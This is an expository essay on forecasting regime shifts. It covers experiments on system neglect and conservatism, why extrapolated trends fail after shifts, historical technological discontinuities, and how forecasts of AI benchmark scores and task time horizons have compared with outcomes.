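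In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, at 9 cents for each correct answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for Bayes' rule. This time they generally overreacted, changing their prediction after 16.1 per cent of balls when Bayes' rule called for 11.3 per cent. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first predicted blue when the probability of a shift was only 11 per cent on average. In the most unstable and least noisy condition, they waited until it was 90 per cent. The second figure slightly exaggerates the delay, because a single blue ball in that condition raises the probability from about 20 per cent to about 70 per cent, so even a perfect player would never switch at exactly 50 per cent.

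The urns were almost identical in the first and third studies, yet people adjusted their stated probabilities too little and changed their predictions too often. Massey and Wu suggest that anchoring explains part of the difference. Someone who states a probability can start from zero, or from the last number given, and adjust it upwards too slowly. A choice between red and blue does not allow gradual adjustment. If they are right, anchoring makes probability forecasts generally slower to change, on top of the effects of system neglect, and an organisation's analysts might revise their stated probabilities too slowly while its managers change plans too often. Massey and Wu did not test this explanation directly, and they also suspect that a choice between two colours encourages people to predict the colour of the last ball.

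In *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts*, Seifert, Ulu and Guha (2023) had participants set prices in experimental insurance markets. Prices showed system neglect when participants initially thought a shift unlikely, but not when they thought one likely. Seifert and colleagues propose that signals of a shift also change how much risk people will accept, which amplifies the neglect in one case and dampens it in the other.

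### Conservatism and the weight of evidence

In the 1960s, psychologists found that people revise their beliefs too little, a tendency Ward Edwards called conservatism. In his experiments, participants judged which of two bags a series of poker chips had come from, and the bag never changed. Other researchers then seemed to find the opposite, that people draw bold conclusions from tiny samples. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) proposed a way to reconcile the two findings, and system neglect grew out of that idea.

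Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it looks, from its weight, which is how reliable it is. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be biased 70 per cent towards heads or 70 per cent towards tails. Four heads in five tosses looks striking, while 32 heads in 60 looks close to even. Under Bayes' rule, only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters, and it is three in the small sample and four in the large one. The probability that the coin favours heads is 93 per cent after the five tosses and 97 per cent after the 60, yet people find the five tosses more convincing. They react too strongly to small samples with striking results and too weakly to large samples with unremarkable ones, and the early studies of conservatism mostly used large samples.

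Conservatism may also be partly due to the strength of the signals that researchers chose. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) cite a survey of more than 500 experimental conditions from 21 earlier papers, none of which used a signal weaker than 60/40. They gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths. People underreacted to signals stronger than about 64/36 and overreacted to weaker ones, treating the weakest as roughly twice as informative as they were. Massey and Wu similarly estimated that participants overweighted balls from the 60/40 urns and underweighted those from the 90/10 urns. They also note that even Edwards' participants revised too much when the bags were 55/45.

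Augenblick and colleagues also found the pattern outside the laboratory, where nobody knows the correct belief. Their method uses the fact that a person who follows Bayes' rule should change an estimate only when learning something. Uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an estimate of 10 per cent and zero once the outcome is known. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in the estimate until the outcome is known must add up to 0.09 on average. If the estimate jumps straight to the outcome, it moves by 0.9 one time in ten and by 0.1 the other nine, and the squares average 0.09. A forecaster who goes from 10 to 30 per cent and back again has made squared changes totalling 0.08 but is as uncertain as before. One such swing proves little, but a large set of forecasts that repeatedly swing this way must contain overreaction.

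They applied the test to more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting exchange and to over 4 million daily prices of options on the American stock market. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and each day's news revealed little about it. Close to the end, when news was more informative, prices moved too little or by about the right amount. Time to the outcome is only a rough measure of signal strength, and prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs. Still, the traders had real money at stake, which makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as a product of small rewards and unfamiliar urn problems.

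### Whether practice helps

In the 2005 experiments, the urns and the chance of a switch changed after every sequence, so participants had little time to get used to any one system. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), each of 240 students stayed in a single system for 20 sequences of ten balls and was told after each sequence whether and exactly when a switch had happened.

Practice helped only modestly. Over the whole experiment, 43 of 48 comparisons between systems were consistent with system neglect, as were 40 of 48 in the last four sequences. Students earned $11.05 on average. Following Bayes' rule would have earned $12.95, and always answering 50 per cent would have earned $8.00. Students' earnings relative to Bayes' rule did not improve significantly overall. The clearest gains came with the 90/10 urns.

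Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the feedback was. They show that a simple rule, such as adding a fixed amount to the estimate after each blue ball and subtracting another after each red one, comes close to Bayes' rule if the amounts suit the system. The best addition is about 5 points with 60/40 urns and a 2 per cent switching chance, and about 58 points with 90/10 urns and a 20 per cent chance. Students have to discover the right amounts from sequences that may be misleading. The amounts that would have earned the most on one sequence from the 90/10 urns also did well on nearly all the others, whereas the best amounts for one sequence from the 75/25 urns would have earned anything from a gain of 77 cents to a loss of 64 cents on other sequences. Students improved more where the amounts that worked on one sequence also worked on the next.

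Experience may do little to teach forecasters to spot rare shifts, because people are most likely to overreact when signals are noisy, and practice helped least in those conditions. The students also received prompt, unambiguous feedback, whereas Li and colleagues describe feedback in ordinary life as "delayed, ambiguous, and obscure". A forecaster of technological change may see only one or two shifts in a career. Li and colleagues suggest keeping better records and reviewing several cases together, since lessons from many sequences are more dependable than a lesson from the latest one. They did not test either remedy, and forecasters cannot review past cases of an event with no precedents.

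### What might cause the neglect

In a recent brain-imaging study, *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu repeated the urn task with switching chances of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. They scanned 30 people doing the task and ran control experiments with 60 others, some of whom judged urns that never switched and some of whom only typed in numbers. They found the same pattern of over- and underreaction. In a 2025 preprint of the study, *Detecting Regime Shifts*, they report that participants treated a 1 per cent switching chance as if it were about 3.7 per cent and a 10 per cent chance as if it were 6.5 per cent.

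The two kinds of neglect involved different parts of the brain. Sensitivity to the reliability of the balls was related to activity in a network across the frontal and parietal lobes. Sensitivity to the switching chance was related to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The behaviour also suggests that the two are separate, because participants who distorted one quantity were no more likely to distort the other, though thirty people are too few to rule out a weak link. If the two skills are separate, a forecaster who is good at telling reliable evidence from unreliable may still have a poor sense of how often regimes change.

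The scans do not establish why people neglect the system. In comments eLife published with the paper, a reviewer said that several other mechanisms could produce the same answers. Participants might treat each switching chance as closer to the experiment's average of about 5 per cent than it was, shift every answer towards 50 per cent, or just be bad at using numerical probabilities. Wang and colleagues replied that the 2005 studies had dealt with such concerns.

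That reply is only partly convincing. Shading towards 50 per cent cannot explain the second study, where the correct answers were already near 50, or the third, where nobody had to state a probability. But participants in all three studies saw a range of systems and could have pulled their judgements of each one towards the average. The training experiment is better evidence, because each student saw only one system and had no such average to go by. System neglect was somewhat weaker there than in 2005 but did not disappear. Averaging within the experiment may therefore explain some of the effect, though students might also have pulled their judgements towards a guess they brought with them.

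That pull is a mistake for someone who has been told the true switching chance, but it can be sensible outside the laboratory. A forecaster with a shaky estimate that a technology shifts regime once in a hundred years should move it towards the rate for comparable technologies. Anyone who took the first estimate as correct would mistake this adjustment for system neglect.

### From urns to technology

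Everyone in these experiments knows q and d, so an observer can tell when a participant has underreacted. For a technology, people dispute both. Suppose three surprising results arrive in successive years, and each is three times as likely if progress has entered a faster regime. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the shift has happened is 4 per cent if the chance of such a shift is 0.1 per cent a year, 29 per cent if it is 1 per cent, 69 per cent if it is 5 per cent, and 93 per cent if it is 20 per cent. When AI forecasters bring their dates forward by a year or two after a surprising result, an observer therefore cannot tell from the size of the revision alone whether they moved too little.

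The reliability of the evidence matters as much. If the forecaster who puts the yearly chance of a shift at 5 per cent thinks each result is only 1.5 times as likely under the faster regime, perhaps because the test that produced it was easy to game, the answer drops from 69 to 29 per cent. A colleague who trusts the evidence fully but puts the yearly chance at 1 per cent gets the same answer. Because they reach it from different assumptions, their estimates may differ after the next piece of evidence.

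Draws from an urn are also independent once the urn is fixed, whereas news about technology often repeats itself. Three articles about one laboratory result should count as a single draw. With a 5 per cent switching chance and evidence of the 75/25 kind, counting that result as three successive draws gives a 69 per cent probability of a change instead of the correct 14 per cent. A sceptic can make the opposite error by dismissing three separate results as one more wave of hype.

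Participants in the experiments knew exactly what the new regime would look like, but a technology may also change gradually or in a direction nobody has described. Foucault's *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* indicates that people learn differently when their surroundings change continuously than when they change in jumps. However, system neglect does not seem to depend on jumps, as Li and colleagues cite a 2011 study of demand forecasting that found it in a series with continuous change.

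Interests can also affect whether people accept that a regime has changed. Massey and Wu note that a shopkeeper with a chain of physical stores has reasons to doubt that retail is moving online. Cost can also delay action, as it may have done at TEPCO, and either interests or cost might explain Schwinn's slowness. A government that prepares for a dangerous shift it considers unlikely is not necessarily overreacting. A precaution that costs £1 million and would prevent a £100 million loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1 per cent.

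The experiments are still relevant. Participants neglected the system's parameters even when they were on the screen, and people who have to estimate those parameters themselves could easily neglect them more. The betting and options markets show much the same bias without any stated parameters. The findings therefore suggest that people forecasting technology will probably overreact to an isolated, ambiguous result that interrupts a long steady trend, and underreact to a large body of consistent evidence that the trend has changed.

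Massey and Wu advise decision makers to put more effort into studying their environment and less into the latest signal. Before the next result arrives, a forecaster could write down how often comparable technologies have changed pace and how probable various results would be with and without a shift. For example, a 1 per cent yearly chance of a shift and a likelihood ratio of 3 imply a probability of about 3 per cent after the first surprise. If the forecaster then feels sure that everything has changed, or that nothing could have, one of the recorded numbers must be wrong, and other people can ask which one.

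## How extrapolated trends fail when technology changes pace

Many forecasts come from a formula fitted to past data rather than from a person's judgement. Fading memories and favourite analogies don't bias a formula, but its forecasts can still err in the same direction for years after a regime shift.

### Why a good model keeps missing

In the 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry explained why forecasts can keep missing in the same direction after a lasting change. Most economic models assume that a quantity such as growth or inflation returns to a normal level after a disturbance. Suppose the normal level is 10 and half of any gap closes each period, so a reading of 14 leads to a forecast of 12. Now the normal level moves to 20 and the quantity settles there. The model still uses 10 as the normal level, so it forecasts 15. The next reading is 20 again, and the forecast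 is 5 too low in that period and every later one.

A forecaster who predicts the same value as last period misses by 10 when the shift happens and is right from then on. If the quantity instead moves to its new level gradually, closing half the gap each period, this crude forecast misses by 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, while the model still misses by 5 every time.

Clements and Hendry concluded that most serious forecast failures are caused by shifts in the average level of what is being forecast. Leaving a relevant variable out of a model makes forecasts less precise, but the errors roughly cancel out as long as the averages don't change. Even a perfect description of the old regime gives no protection once the average shifts. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, adds that naive forecasts are often hard to beat.

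Models of British output growth failed in this way in the recession of 2008–09, but models of British unemployment did not, probably because lower interest rates offset the fall in growth and unemployment's normal level hardly changed. The software company Timberlake describes similar runs of errors in official forecasts of British productivity and euro-area inflation. It calls charts of these forecasts "hedgehog graphs" because each year's forecast sticks out from the line of actual results like a spine.

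### What the remedies cost

One remedy, intercept correction, adds the latest error to the next forecast. In the example, the model's forecast of 15 was 5 too low, so the next forecast becomes 20. Another remedy, differencing, removes the fixed normal level and works from recent changes, and its simplest form predicts the same value as last period.

Both remedies discard information that is useful while the old regime lasts, and both carry random disturbances into the next forecast. The table shows the typical size of the error (root mean squared error) in the same example, with random disturbances of standard deviation 3.

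| Forecast | Stable times | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway back to 10 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Halfway back to 10, plus the last error | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Same as last period | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Intercept correction makes the typical error about 40 per cent larger in stable times. Even after the shift, it would make forecasts worse if the disturbances had a standard deviation above 5, because the noise it adds would outweigh the persistent error it removes. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from simulations, finding that correcting for past errors helps when errors persist from one period to the next and can otherwise make forecasts worse.

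These remedies also require at least one earlier forecast error to learn from. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) explores a way around this for the 2021 surge in inflation, which most forecasters missed. It uses the errors that a simple model would have made during the inflation of the 1970s to correct the later forecasts. But a forecaster would first have had to decide that 2021 resembled the 1970s, so the problem of choosing an analogy remains.

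### When the growth rate shifts

In technology, the growth rate itself often changes. Over 24 months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. A forecaster who updates the starting figure each year but still assumes a seven-month doubling time after it has fallen to four months will predict 3.3-fold growth over the next year, see eightfold growth, and make the same mistake the following year.

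The equivalent of "same as last period" is to extend the latest growth rate, but a rate measured over a short period is unreliable. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by 49 per cent in four months. If the last measurement is 35 per cent too high, the quantity will appear to have doubled in that time, and the forecaster will predict 64-fold growth over the next two years instead of 11-fold. If the rate were measured over 24 months, the last measurement would have to be about six times its true value to cause the same error. Measuring over a longer period makes the forecast less sensitive to such errors, but a real change in the growth rate then takes longer to detect.

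People who extrapolate without calculating also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and instruction about exponential growth did not help. The students who guessed the product of the numbers from 1 to 8 made a similar error. A forecaster who uses a calculator avoids this bias but can still use the wrong doubling time.

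### Two decades of low solar forecasts

Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a pattern in the main solar power scenario of the International Energy Agency's annual World Energy Outlook. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at about that level. Annual installations kept growing, but the agency corrected only the level and left the projected growth rate near zero.

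In a 2025 pv magazine article, researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022. Even in the 2022 outlook's net-zero emissions scenario, annual installations peaked at 657 gigawatts in 2040. Actual installations had already reached 593 gigawatts in 2024.

The IEA's scenarios describe what would happen under particular government policies, so they are not simple forecasts. The LUT researchers, who favour a fully renewable energy system, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. But commercial analysts who were trying to predict the solar market made similar errors. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie projected in 2019 that installations would level off at 120 to 125 gigawatts a year through 2024. Installations reached about 135 gigawatts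 in 2020, during the pandemic. The research firm BloombergNEF forecast in 2019 that 124 to 157 gigawatts would be installed in 2021, and later raised that range to 160 to 209 gigawatts.

Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* reports that in 2021 the IEA raised its near-term forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 per cent. Yet one scenario in the IEA's 2025 outlook again has annual solar installations staying near their latest level, at around 540 gigawatts, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. This time the scenario could be right, since electricity grids are having trouble absorbing so much solar power. But someone who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be correct, so one success would be weak evidence that the method works.

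### How often technologies jump

Solar power grew fast but fairly steadily. The research group AI Impacts looked for more abrupt progress in the history of technology, and measured each jump in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later it reached 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, classes a discontinuity as large if it is at least 100 years, and as robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

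*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them, caused by ten events in total. Its clearest case is the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. On average, each trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity, or 1 per cent per decade. These discontinuities accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in the average trend.

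The share of 12 in 38 is a seriously flawed base rate because AI Impacts (2019) looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and it acknowledges that its cases are heavily skewed as a result. The share is therefore closer to an upper limit than an estimate. Separately, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies and gives a rough guess that about four would count as large and robust. That would be 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the AI Impacts cases.

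The size of a jump also depends on the curve drawn through the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But the warships had been growing along a steeper curve, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

The ten-year threshold also works poorly for fast-moving fields. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, or in image recognition when the influential AlexNet system appeared in 2012. But for a quantity that doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is more than a 140,000-fold increase. An AI system could arrive three years ahead of trend, which would alarm anyone preparing for it, and still not count as a discontinuity by this measure.

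### Steps, steeper trends and thresholds

For AI, a more useful definition of a capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do, over the interval being forecast, that is much larger than the earlier trend implied. Forecasters mainly need to know what happens after the jump, which depends on the kind of jump.

In a step, ability rises suddenly but the trend does not become steeper. The *Great Eastern* is an extreme case, since by many measures no one built a larger ship for forty years. After a step, a forecaster should raise the starting point but keep the same growth rate.

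If the trend itself becomes steeper, the forecaster has to change the growth rate too. For example, the maximum working temperature of superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until researchers discovered a new family of ceramics in 1986 and 1987. After that it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

In the first few months after a sudden gain, it is hard to tell a one-time jump from the start of a faster trend. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A sudden gain may therefore be a warning of more fast progress, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

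Steady progress can also look like a jump when it crosses a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster every year but could not cross the Atlantic, so they had no effect on the record for crossing it. When their range reached the required 1,600 miles or so in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners. A forecaster could have anticipated this jump by tracking the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by looking only at crossing times.

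### How steady progress produces a sudden score

AI tests have thresholds too. In a common model of test scores, the share of questions a system answers correctly follows a logistic curve:

share correct = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − b)))

Here a is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and s is the slope, or how sharply success depends on ability. For the success rate to rise from 5 to 95 per cent, s(a − b) must rise from −2.94 to 2.94, a change of 5.89. With a slope of 0.3 per point, that takes 19.6 points of ability. If ability rises by 15 points a year, the success rate goes from 5 to 95 per cent in about 16 months. With a slope of 0.6, it takes about 8 months.

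| Months since the score reached 5% | Score, slope 0.3 | Score, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 0.06% | less than 0.01% |
| −6 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 51% |
| 8 | 51% | 96% |
| 12 | 83% | 99.8% |
| 16 | 96% | more than 99.9% |

Ability rises at the same rate throughout the table. But if a forecaster saw the score in the middle column rise from 0.06 to 5 per cent in a year and extended that in a straight line, they would expect it to take another 18 years to reach 95 per cent. The slope tends to be steeper when the questions are similar in difficulty, because then a system becomes able to answer most of them at about the same time.

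*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that much of the suddenness came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model earns a mark only if it gets all five digits of an answer right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its chance of earning the mark rises from 3 to 59 per cent. The models in that dispute are now obsolete, but the point about scoring still holds. Even so, the change is sudden for a person who needs the whole answer, and a smoother measure gives that person a warning only if somebody is already tracking it.

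### What AI's recent scores show

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that this makes the index broad but harder to interpret than a measure in familiar units. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. It then rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. On this measure, the trend became steeper in 2024 and has been fairly steady since.

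Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). If ability rose steadily by 15 points a year, a test with a slope of just under 0.4 would show the same increase, so the result is weak evidence of a regime shift. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43.

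Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports a best score of 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September. Steady progress of 15 points a year would explain this rise only if the slope were about 0.8 or 0.9. The slope could be that steep if the puzzles are similar in difficulty, but developers may also have improved their models faster on this kind of task than on others.

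The foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a second score for the same day, 99.9 per cent, from a run that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps available as it works. The underlying model was the same in both runs, so the 37-point difference came from the test set-up. Anyone who compared the March score with 99.9 per cent would be mixing changes in the model with changes in the test set-up.

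A few results do look like more than a threshold effect. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length of tasks that AI models can complete without writing out their reasoning, based on the time a person would need. The best models in the first half of 2026 managed tasks of about three minutes with 50 per cent reliability, and this figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the new model at probably 15 to 40 minutes, roughly two to three years ahead of the trend. The model scored near the limit of what the test can measure, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, and a single result cannot show whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

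### Measuring how long a task AI can complete

The most widely used chart of AI progress also measures tasks by human time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

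According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful answers, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

But the longest horizons are also the least certain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, but only to 31 out of 228. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, its estimated horizon has no clear upper limit. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is far wider than the 35 per cent error that was enough to turn a seven-month doubling time into a four-month one in the earlier example. Small choices in the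 analysis also matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 per cent.

In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold a year, so the expected slowdown had not yet appeared.

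Equal multiples of METR's time horizon may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so a model that can do the shorter ones can do most of the longer ones too. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When they estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the result closely matched METR's original chart, so the overall trend still holds. However, they warn that difficulty could also level off across some range of longer tasks, where a small gain in ability would again produce a large jump in the horizon.

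The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores them and that none involves working with other people or AI systems. METR's newer tests address some of this. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

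In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show much shorter horizons than METR's chart implies. He also says that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart would predict. Company data have their own weaknesses, since staff choose which tasks to give the AI. But if Naam is right, a forecaster who extends METR's trend could misjudge how soon AI will take over long projects at work, even if the trend on the chart continues.

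### Predicting when a trend will end

Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that a trend will continue. After a burst of pyramid building in ancient Egypt, nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years. In 1956, the airspeed record began rising by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16, but it has since stalled at about 2,200 miles per hour. A forecast that extended the faster rate indefinitely would have been badly wrong.

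Long extrapolations of AI trends can also fail if the pace of progress changes. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, fits a straight line to the logarithms of METR's figures for ten GPT models and extends it to the end of 2030. That is five years beyond the data, which cover less than seven years.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same data could support a plateau. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. An S-curve looks exponential at first, but its growth slows after an inflection point, and it levels off at twice its height at that point. In their fit, the inflection point was 6 June 2025. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about three hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly six hours at most.

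The S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues caution that this comparison is not rigorous. They measured errors in raw time, while METR's method uses logarithms. A 10 per cent miss is 18 minutes for a three-hour horizon but 24 seconds for a four-minute one. After squaring, the first error counts about 2,000 times as much as the second, so the result depends almost entirely on the last few models.

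Early data are also of very little use for predicting where an S-curve will level off. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged, so early data fit both curves equally well. The curves separate only as growth begins to slow.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next model's result did not follow the S-curve. A single result could have been noise, since even the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval that began at five hours. But the working week reported in November is far longer than six hours, even allowing for the change in tasks. The blog compares the mistake to the solar forecasts and to United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to level off.

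Ge and colleagues had said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own, and their broader argument does not depend on that one curve. In a second model, they treated AI ability as the product of two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers began training into models in 2024. A series of such curves can look exponential as long as a new technique takes off when the last one slows down. Airspeed grew this way as jets replaced propellers, until no further technology was worth the cost. On this account, the trend in AI continues only if researchers keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, and no one can tell from the past trend whether they will.

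Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as a default for people who have no view on how long a trend will last. Under this rule, a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. In one version, a trend that has lasted n years has an m/(n + m) chance of ending within the next m years. The uniform prior gives nearly the same formula for a record without disasters. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend is about seven years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent.

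But the answer depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend is the faster one that started in 2024, it is about three years old, and the chance that it ends within two years is 40 per cent. Both starting dates are defensible, so a forecaster who uses the rule still needs an argument about what might run out, such as money, electricity or new training methods, and roughly when.

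## How forecasts of AI progress have compared with events

Forecasters have been putting dates and numbers on AI progress since at least 2016, and many of those dates have now passed. Most of the outcomes so far concern capability, meaning how well AI systems perform on a test. A few concern economic effects such as revenue, but nobody can yet score the forecasts of catastrophe.

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021–2023

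In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Leading models have long since mastered both.

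*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7 per cent on MATH in the first year, but it scored 50.3 per cent. On MMLU they expected 57.1 per cent, and the best score was about 68 per cent. Both results fell in the far upper tail of the group's probability distribution, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The forecasters also somewhat underestimated progress in recognising actions in videos, but slightly overestimated progress on a fourth test, which measures whether a system still recognises pictures altered to fool it.

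The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck, because Google's winning result came out on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best score was still about 7 per cent, and the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have looked a little high. However, the same forecasters had expected scores to pass 50 per cent only in 2025, so they would still have been wrong if the question had closed later.

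Hypermind's software also limited the width of the distributions people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought this might explain his miss on MMLU but not on MATH, where he said the result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the MATH score in 2026, using a tool without these limits. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3 per cent, the level Google's model reached four years early.

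Steinhardt suspected that most AI researchers would have done even worse, since the high forecast for 2025 had surprised him too. He therefore registered his own predictions in July 2022 for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the results. The best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month of information, beat both Steinhardt and Metaculus on MATH, but the MMLU result fell far outside their distribution for the second year running. Steinhardt had warned that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5 per cent looked too low, because combining two existing advances should already have produced 74.2 per cent.

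He concluded that experts can forecast AI reasonably well if they write down numbers and have something to gain from being right. His poor opinion of them a year earlier had come from hallway conversations. Two questions are a very small sample, though, and experts who volunteer a public forecast may forecast better than their colleagues.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

At about the same time, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a much larger exercise. Its tournament on threats to humanity brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuading others with good reasons. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

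By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension. The olympiad is the annual world competition for school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

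| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

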